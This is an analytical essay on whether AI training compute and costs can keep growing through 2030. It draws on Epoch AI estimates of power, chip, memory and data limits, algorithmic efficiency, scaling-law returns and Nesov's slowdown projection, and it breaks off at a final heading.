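In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. It estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow, assuming that the run lasted two to nine months and that one company could get 10% to 40% of the supply.

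| Limit | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
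| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay while signals travel between chips. Training is a long series of updates to the model, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. Developers can process more data in each update, but beyond some point this helps little, so latency limits how much useful training can be done in a few months.

The researchers expected power to run short first and chips second. They based their power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

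Power has been less restrictive than the study projected. Its central estimate was that the best-supplied US company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run in 2030. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in 2025, and if the record keeps doubling at that rate, one site will reach 5 gigawatts, the top of the study's range for 2030, around the end of 2028. The study had conservatively assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast.

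Chip supply has also grown quickly. The researchers expected production of AI processors to rise by 30% to 100% a year, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP to need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that its computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. At that pace it would have 28 million by the end of 2027, which would be enough to do the run three years early if it used its chips for little else.

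The shortage in chip supply has moved from packaging to memory. In 2024, researchers named both as bottlenecks. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of what chip designers spent on components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* puts total component spending at $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, with high-bandwidth memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase.

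No training run has come close to the latency limit, whose low end is about 3,000 times the nearly 10^27 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra. To reach the study's headline run by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from Astra's level, much faster than the largest publicly known run has grown since early 2025. So the supply of chips and power is ahead of the study's projections, but training runs are behind. The study claimed only that such a run would be possible, and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion, and listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

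### Why larger clusters take longer

Epoch AI was less optimistic in its 2025 analysis, which estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model. A developer that needs less than $30 million of computing can rent it almost immediately. A $3 billion cluster often requires a new data centre, and $300 billion of computing may require new chip factories. Going from $30 million to $300 billion, a ten-thousandfold increase, adds four to five years to the wait.

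Longer waits slow growth by delaying investment. Nobody knows how profitable a cluster a thousand times larger would be, so investors are likely to fund one step, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. The longer each step takes, the later they can make that decision.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it doubles every ten and a half months (0.88 years), and six doublings bring it to about $1 trillion in late 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. That seems a lot when less than two orders of magnitude separate $15 billion from $1 trillion, but the delays accumulate. Suppose that investors pause after every doubling. A doubling is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so each round takes about 0.3 years longer than the one before, and six rounds take

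6 × 0.88 + 0.3 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 9.8 years

which leads from mid-2025 to 2035.

The date in this calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If investors committed to tenfold steps, the trillion-dollar stock would arrive only about a year late. If each tenfold increase lengthened the wait by four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, the stock would arrive in about 2032 even with a pause after every doubling. The researchers also acknowledge that better tests of what models can earn would let investors decide sooner, and that governments or automated construction could shorten the waits.

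Factories and grid connections do take time, but the assumption that investors will also pause has not held up well so far. OpenAI's compute bill roughly tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth the calculation starts with, and lenders financed much of Anthropic's expansion before its revenue took off.

The argument also concerns a developer's total computing, of which a single training run uses only part. Epoch AI thought that even if growth in the total slowed, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of it.

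### How much of the world's computing is left

The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In the illustration that Epoch AI published in May 2026, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is then

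20% × (4/3)^t

The share of the world's AI chips needed would be about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would reach 100% a few months into the sixth year.

The two developers may run out of room to grow sooner. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, using November 2026 figures, that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, the two developers' share doubles in about 19 months and reaches 100% around the autumn of 2029. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, want more chips too. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the five developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then probably in operation. The 6.1 million and 38% figures are uncertain because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much of their hardware goes to frontier models.

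Once the leaders have most of the chips, their computing power can keep quadrupling every year only if chip output does too. Epoch AI says spending would then have to more than double every year. If performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7 to 3.1 times a year. Even at 2.7 times, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become almost $20 trillion in 2030, about half of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

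A single training run has more room to grow than a developer's total computing does. Astra's 100,000 chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, probably around 1% of the world's working AI chips when it was trained. If runs stay equally long and their compute grows fivefold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold, a run would need a tenth of all AI chips by about early 2030. A company might just manage that, since one company could get between 10% and 40% of them, according to the 2024 study. If a run like Astra's costs $1 billion today and the cost of the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year, the largest would cost about $80 billion by then, or 0.2% of US GDP. Physical supply could support several more years of growth in the largest runs, but they would leave a shrinking share of chips for experiments and customers.

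### Sold out until 2028

Memory is the clearest shortage of late 2026. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make roughly 90% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and that AI data centres were on course to use about 70% of it in 2026.

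HBM is a form of DRAM and uses the same wafers as other kinds, so factories can make more of it only by making less of something else. It also needs more wafer capacity than ordinary memory. A Samsung executive expected HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to almost 30% in 2027. If total DRAM production barely grows, HBM production would rise by about 50%, far less than the 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing capacity. Capacity could then keep growing at its old rate only if newer chips did much more computing with each gigabyte of memory. Suppliers can already meet only 60% to 70% of the demand for conventional DRAM, according to eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027*.

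Samsung expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron's chief executive also expects supply to be much tighter in those two years than in 2026. Memory makers profit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But AI and cloud companies are acting as if they believe the forecasts, signing contracts for three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Moody's, which does not sell memory, found that buyers had reserved nearly all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz.

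Long contracts should make manufacturers less afraid of building too much, but they don't make factories open any sooner. TrendForce expects little growth in DRAM supply before 2028, and the head of the Taiwanese memory company TeamGroup thinks supply will catch up with demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

Power is scarce in particular places. According to Moody's, a grid connection can take years in Northern Virginia, the largest US data-centre hub, and up to ten years in some European hubs. Building in the United States has also become slower and more expensive than expected. Developers therefore value sites that already have a large power connection and permits over what Epoch AI calls "an empty parcel of land". To get enough of these sites, Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread 1.43 gigawatts across five of them, with different developers.

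Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, usually with gas turbines. Others could accept an occasional cut in supply. A Duke University study cited in the Dwarkesh Podcast post found that the US grid had room for another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres reduced their use for about 22 hours a year. This would be enough only until about 2028 in the post's more bullish scenarios.

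Neither solution helps when local residents object to the data centre itself. Key4biz interprets the November 2026 US midterm elections as a demand for stricter rules on data centres and more local say over new projects. That is one publication's interpretation, and it is too early to know how many projects new rules would stop. Delays at some sites are more likely than a national halt, since states that want the investment can still approve projects.

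### More money for the same computing

When supply can't grow quickly, buyers bid up prices. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer that rents its chips then pays about 30% more for a training run with the same number of operations. In the worked example with costs growing 2.4 times a year, one such rise would make a run cost as much as US GDP about four months sooner. A developer that bought its chips earlier pays no more than before, although it could now earn more by renting them out.

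A developer in a hurry may pay well above the usual rate for computing power. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and for part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the rate would be $5.70 per H100-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. The true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium.

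The same effect appears on a larger scale in forecasts for 2027, where the shortage accounts for some of the record spending. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while the number of servers shipped rises by almost 36%. This implies that the average server will cost about 40% more. Part of that increase pays for more powerful machines, but TrendForce also blames expensive memory and other components. It raised its forecast for growth in cloud companies' capital spending from 50% to 60%, partly because suppliers now want payment in advance, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

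Until now, better chips have more than made up for higher prices. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023. Combined with 70% annual growth in spending, that implies that new computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches its actual growth. If spending rises 60% in 2027 and the gain per dollar continues, new capacity will grow 2.4-fold. If higher memory prices cancel the gain, it will grow only 1.6-fold. The lower figure is a real possibility, because a three-year average could easily hide a recent slowdown.

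AI developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. Its estimates of current supply and demand were wide enough to overlap. By November, Epoch AI had found that capacity for agents, which carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Demand still seems to be growing faster. If it continues to, customers will pay more for the best models, and developers will lose more revenue for each chip they reserve for training.

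### Memory before power

On present evidence, memory is the first limit. Its price has risen more than fivefold in a year, buyers have reserved the supply for the next two years, and an analyst at Moody's believes the large cloud companies would have spent more in 2026 if they could have got more of it. A company that lacks a grid connection can buy turbines or build in another state, but only three companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none can meet demand.

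China's experience suggests that abundant power is of limited use without advanced chips. The country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds generating capacity far faster, yet Huawei's large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. US export controls account for much of the difference, so the comparison is a poor guide to what would happen in a free market. The research firm SemiAnalysis has named China's shortage of domestic high-bandwidth memory as the main constraint on the country's chip output.

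The memory shortage is more likely to slow growth than to stop it. Measured by computing power, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, during the shortage. If new memory factories open on time in 2028, grid connections and approvals for multi-gigawatt sites will probably become the tightest physical limit. The industry may also be short of money by then, because spending growth of 70% a year would exceed the known sources of finance by 2028. Companies have to decide early which of these problems to expect, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a cluster for 2030 needs a site by 2028.

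## Will cheaper computing or diminishing returns stop costs from rising?

Matching a given AI model's performance probably gets about three times cheaper every year, perhaps much more, while training the best model keeps getting more expensive. Developers have put their savings into larger runs. They might stop before money or chips run out, either because efficiency alone gives them enough progress or because larger runs no longer improve a model enough to pay for themselves. The second possibility is more serious, because much of the recent improvement in models has come from uses of computing other than larger runs.

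### How fast a given model gets cheaper

Matching an existing model gets cheaper as chips do more computation per dollar and as better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed. An older estimate of the gain in chip performance per dollar was about 30% a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That average is a poor guide to any single year because nearly all of the gain came in one burst. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

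Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for the same performance falls two- to sixfold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold, according to the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Its author says the guess might change from day to day.

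Some estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. The 60-fold figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is a weighted average, but the median of the same data is only 16-fold.

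The estimates differ so much partly because researchers have only a few data points from which to draw trends. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. Much of the progress in the higher estimates may also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, but Google had already paid to train BERT. Distillation therefore saves money for companies that are catching up but does little for the leading company. It can't fully explain the higher estimates, though, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

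Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train in 2025. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year and chips by 49%, matching it after *t* years would cost $490 million / (1.49 × *a*)^*t*.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $160 million | $55 million | $18 million |
| 3 times | $110 million | $25 million | $5.5 million |
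| 10 times | $33 million | $2.2 million | $150,000 |

The first two rows are the safer ones. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Why the best model costs more anyway

Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in the formula g = f / p, because f is simply the growth in compute that developers choose to use. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) does include it. If developers want effective compute to grow by a factor of e each year, costs grow by

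g = e / (a × p)

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold (e = 15). Computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so costs grow by a factor of g = 15 / (3 × 1.49), or about 3.4. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year and developers still wanted only 15 times more effective compute each year, costs would nearly stop rising. If developers kept multiplying their compute by five, costs would still grow 3.4-fold a year and the models would improve faster.

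Developers have mostly reinvested their savings from efficiency improvements. A company that keeps its savings risks falling behind rivals that have found similar improvements and kept spending. OpenAI made its final training run smaller for GPT-5, but its total research spending still rose.

Some of the best algorithms also save much more on large runs than on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with a modern Transformer cut the compute required 6.3-fold in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in a run of 3 × 10^16. At the scale of the largest runs of 2023, about a decade of improvements cut the compute required by roughly 3,360-fold in total, or 2.2-fold a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over the same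 time. These results depend on extrapolating to runs with about 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiments. But if they are roughly right, a developer has to train large models to get most of the savings.

Finding such improvements also takes computing. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

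Efficiency does limit how long a run should last. A developer that needs a model by a certain date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and worse algorithms. If the work that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate r, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This is largest when L = 1/r. If chips and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold a year, r is about 1.5 and the best length is about eight months.

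Epoch AI puts the limit on training time at about nine months. It found that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects training runs to reach the limit around 2027. Unless developers then added chips faster, compute growth would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, and cost growth from 3.4-fold to 2.4-fold. Starting from $1 billion today, the cost of a run would reach US GDP three to four years later than without the slowdown. The slowdown may not come that soon, because GPT-6 Astra's run reportedly lasted only 90 to 120 days.

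### Cheaper answers, dearer records

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured a similar pattern in the cost of using models. They took the lowest price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model needed to complete a benchmark of science questions, competition mathematics or software repairs.

Among the models that gave the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year in science and 11.7 in mathematics. The estimated fall in software was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it was based on only 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise.

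Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These models tend to be larger and to write much more text before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the total cost rises tenfold. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles, some of which a person would solve for less than $5. The rise is less certain than the fall, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders.

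Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They looked only at open-weight models. Because anyone can run these models, competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Prices fell about 4.6-fold a year, and after dividing by the improvement in chips, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to algorithms. They treated a 30% gain in chip performance per dollar as a 30% fall in price, when the fall is only 23%. The mistake hardly matters, because Epoch AI's newer estimate of a 49% gain also leads to about threefold.

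These are the costs of running models, and training costs could behave differently. But developers increasingly train a model by having it attempt hard problems over and over, so a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to train this way.

### A million times the compute for half the error

The scaling laws that persuaded developers to build larger models also predict steeply diminishing returns. In OpenAI's 2020 version, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. To divide the error by some number, a developer has to multiply compute by that number to the power of 20:

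- for 10% less error, about 8 times the compute
- for 25% less error, about 300 times
- for half the error, 2^20, or about a million times.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, points to the last figure in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI's published chart shows the error falling from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Ord told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, that halving the error again would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that after one more halving "probably it's game over". A later scaling study by other researchers found slightly worse returns than this pattern predicts.

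One more halving could cost as much as a national economy produces in a year. If compute grows fivefold a year from a $1 billion run and chips improve 49% a year, the millionfold increase it requires takes 8.6 years, and the final run costs about $34 trillion, a little more than the United States produces today. Better algorithms would greatly reduce this cost, although, as Ord says, they would not change the shape of the curve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so the halving takes about five years and the final run costs roughly $500 billion. If they improve tenfold a year, it takes three and a half years and the final run costs about $70 billion.

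Ord sees GPT-4.5 as a sign that returns have already weakened. He says it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimates imply 3 to 11 times), yet OpenAI announced it quietly and soon planned to withdraw it. This shows that OpenAI was disappointed with the product, which was expensive to run. It is weaker evidence that the scaling law failed, because the law predicts that ten times the compute reduces error by only 11%.

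### Do the newer methods scale even worse?

After GPT-4, developers turned to two ways of using compute other than pre-training, the usual first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever worked. With inference scaling, the model writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference scaling to giving the employee more time for each job.

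He argues that both newer methods are less efficient than pre-training. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises, a hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference.

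Reinforcement learning looked cheap at first because developers used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the cost of the run. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. Ord imagines a system that would cost $1 an hour to run if its abilities came from pre-training, but might cost $10,000 an hour, far more than a person, if they came from inference. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks about the cost of running agents, which can now handle tasks that take a person hours, and complains that hardly anyone tracks it.

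Epoch AI replies that high prices do not last. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, and the cost had fallen roughly threefold. If the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, even Ord's 10,000-fold premium disappears in four to six years. Epoch AI concedes that the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good agents and because distilled models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

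It also questions Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts contain few points, and the company removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. In smaller experiments, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore too rough a guess about OpenAI's early methods to support a forecast. Ord's argument about paying for each use is stronger, and the rising cost of benchmark records supports it. But longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so rising costs make an agent uneconomic only if they rise faster than the cost of human labor.

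### Less error and more use

Customers pay for what a model can do, and that has improved far more than the error has. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which under the 2020 law removes only a fifth of the error. Few people would have paid for GPT-2, which could handle software tasks that take a person a few seconds, but GPT-4 became the basis of a large business. Ord accepts this and writes that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality.

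Benchmark results have also kept improving, so GPT-4.5 did not mark the end of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the organization's Capabilities Index in September 2026, the highest score so far. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about 8 points apart.

However, this progress is poor evidence that larger training runs are worth their cost. The compute used in the largest publicly known run only about doubled between Grok-3 and Astra. According to Epoch AI's article on software progress, models also improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, most likely because of better data. If developers can keep improving models this way, they have less need for a run that costs a hundred times as much.

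### Is there enough data?

Larger runs need more data as well as more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions. Adding data also brings diminishing returns, since under the 2020 scaling law, halving the error by adding data alone takes about 2,000 times as much data. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that models larger than GPT-4 may have disappointed their developers partly because good books and articles were running out.

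A strict limit on data would keep the cost of a single run far below a national economy's output. At the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, developers would have 400 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for a run with about 60 times the compute of Astra. At fivefold growth a year, runs would reach that size in two and a half years. If Astra cost $1 billion, such a run would cost about $20 billion, or 0.06% of today's US GDP. At the high end, there would be enough data for a run with 200,000 times Astra's compute, and developers would run out of money and chips long before reaching it.

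Developers are already working around the shortage of text. They use models to write synthetic training text, and they pay specialists to prepare examples and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Nobody has shown that synthetic data can replace new human writing at every scale, but it works well where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. So a shortage of text would probably shift spending from pre-training to producing data, and might not reduce the total.

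### Where the spending goes instead

The final training run was already a minor part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and developers have found more uses for compute since then. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Research now includes a lot of inference too, because researchers use AI agents to write and test code. The cost of a final run includes none of this inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, a pace that can't last long because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

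Reinforcement learning also makes the cost of the run itself harder to estimate. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pre-training. They assume lower speeds for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another, because the chips spend most of their time generating text. On those assumptions, one operation of reinforcement learning costs roughly two to seven times as much as one of pre-training. If half of a run's operations are reinforcement learning, treating every operation as pre-training underestimates the run's cost by a factor of about 1.6 to 4.

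A company can also reuse one pre-trained model for several releases, adding more reinforcement learning each time. It is then unclear which release's cost should include the original run. A forecaster who tracks only the largest run could see costs level off while the company's compute bill tripled.

Heavy use could eventually make larger training runs the cheaper way to improve a model. Ord's rule of thumb is that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with longer reasoning makes every use ten times as expensive. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $25 billion a year to run, which is about half of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026. Reasoning ten times longer on every task would add $225 billion a year. A tenfold larger training run would add $9 billion once, plus perhaps $50 billion a year if the larger model cost three times as much to run. On these numbers, the larger run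 is clearly cheaper. OpenAI has not made that choice, perhaps because a shortage of data has lowered the returns to pre-training, or because only a few tasks need long reasoning.

### When would costs level off?

If spending stayed constant, chips that improve 49% and algorithms that improve threefold each year would give developers 4.5 times more effective compute a year. These gains would stop costs from rising if developers were content with that growth. But developers have wanted about 15 times more a year, and they will probably keep wanting it as long as customers leave the second-best model for the best one.

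Copying could make developers less willing to fund more expensive training runs. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A developer whose lead lasts four months has to recover most of the cost of a run in that time. Anthropic's reported annualised revenue of $65 billion amounts to about $22 billion over four months, before expenses, which would easily cover a $1 billion run but not a $100 billion one. Developers would have longer to recover the cost if they could better protect their models from copying, or if customers stayed with them out of habit.

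Diminishing returns would stop training costs from rising once another dollar spent on training brought in less than a dollar. Suppose each tenfold increase in the cost of a run adds the same amount, V, to what the model earns over its life after running costs. An extra dollar spent on a run that costs C then earns V / (2.3 × C), where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten, so the developer should stop when C reaches V / 2.3. If V is $50 billion, the most profitable run costs about $22 billion. For the most profitable run to cost 1% of today's US GDP, V would have to be about $760 billion, nearly six times the combined yearly revenue that press reports give for OpenAI and Anthropic. For it to cost all of US GDP, V would have to be $76 trillion, well over half of what the world now produces in a year.

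## What happens to AI progress if spending stops outgrowing the economy?

AI progress would probably slow to between 30% and 60% of its present speed. It would continue because chips and algorithms would keep improving and developers would keep adding new chips to those they already had. But many forecasts of when AI will transform the economy assume compute keeps multiplying every year, and without that growth some of their dates would be years later.

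### A second 2,000-fold increase

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, estimated in 2025 how sharp the slowdown could be. He looked at how fast the clusters used to train the largest models were growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nesov expected it to have a cluster about 160 times as powerful in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, which means computing power would grow by a factor of 3.55 a year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending.

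| Year | Training system | Cost to build | Largest run in 3.5 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4 billion to $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 billion to $35 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | Not specified | $140 billion to $150 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | Not specified | $770 billion | 6 × 10^29 (implied) |

Nesov considered funding for the 2028 system borderline and thought nobody would pay for the 2030 one unless AI had become far more capable. He reasoned that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns its maker about $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies do, and that only AI that could replace workers would earn enough to justify a trillion-dollar budget.

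In this projection, training systems become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stays flat, only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips remains, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050. Nesov expected the second increase to help less than the first because developers would have run out of natural text. By his estimate, a run on the 2028 system could call for 1,400 trillion tokens, which might mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times.

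These prices are for whole clusters. A 3.5-month run on a $140 billion system would use up about $13 billion of its value, or 0.04% of US GDP in 2028 if the economy grows 5% a year. If Nesov is right, costs will stop outgrowing the economy while a year of US output is still almost 3,000 times the cost of a single run.

### Would cheaper chips bring the date forward?

One reader replied that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut would save only 2.8 years, because it could happen only once. If competition forced prices down before 2029, the cut would speed up progress during the fast period but not in the decades after it.

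Another reader started from the supply of chips. He guessed that factories would produce 1.3 times as much chip area each year and that each square millimetre would do 1.2 times as much computing, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year. Nesov got almost the same rate by assuming that the richest companies' budgets grow 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold. At 1.56-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years and end in about 2045.

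The growth rate of 1.1 times a year seems reasonable. The most expensive projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026. The largest corporate budgets have therefore grown about tenfold in 26 years, or about 1.09 times a year.

The date could also be much later than 2050. A third reader pointed out that chip sales pay for chip research, so chips might nearly stop improving if sales stopped growing. Nesov replied that price-performance had kept improving for decades by means that were hard to predict, and that the research funded by the current boom had yet to produce results. His reply is fair, but the date depends heavily on who is right. A 2,000-fold increase in price-performance would take 42 years at an improvement of 1.2-fold a year, but 19 years at the 1.49-fold rate that Epoch AI now measures.

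Nesov thinks the path would be less smooth, with many AI companies failing in the early 2030s and spending then growing again from a lower level. He also doubts the scenario will happen, since it would happen only if reinforcement learning fails to produce broad new abilities and no other major advance appears before 2045.

That condition looks less likely than it did in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article updated in October 2026, says that reinforcement learning now takes most training compute, and that GPT-6 Astra has saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that its makers designed to stay out of reach. But software can check answers in mathematics, and Nesov doubted whether reinforcement learning would work well elsewhere.

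### What companies have built since

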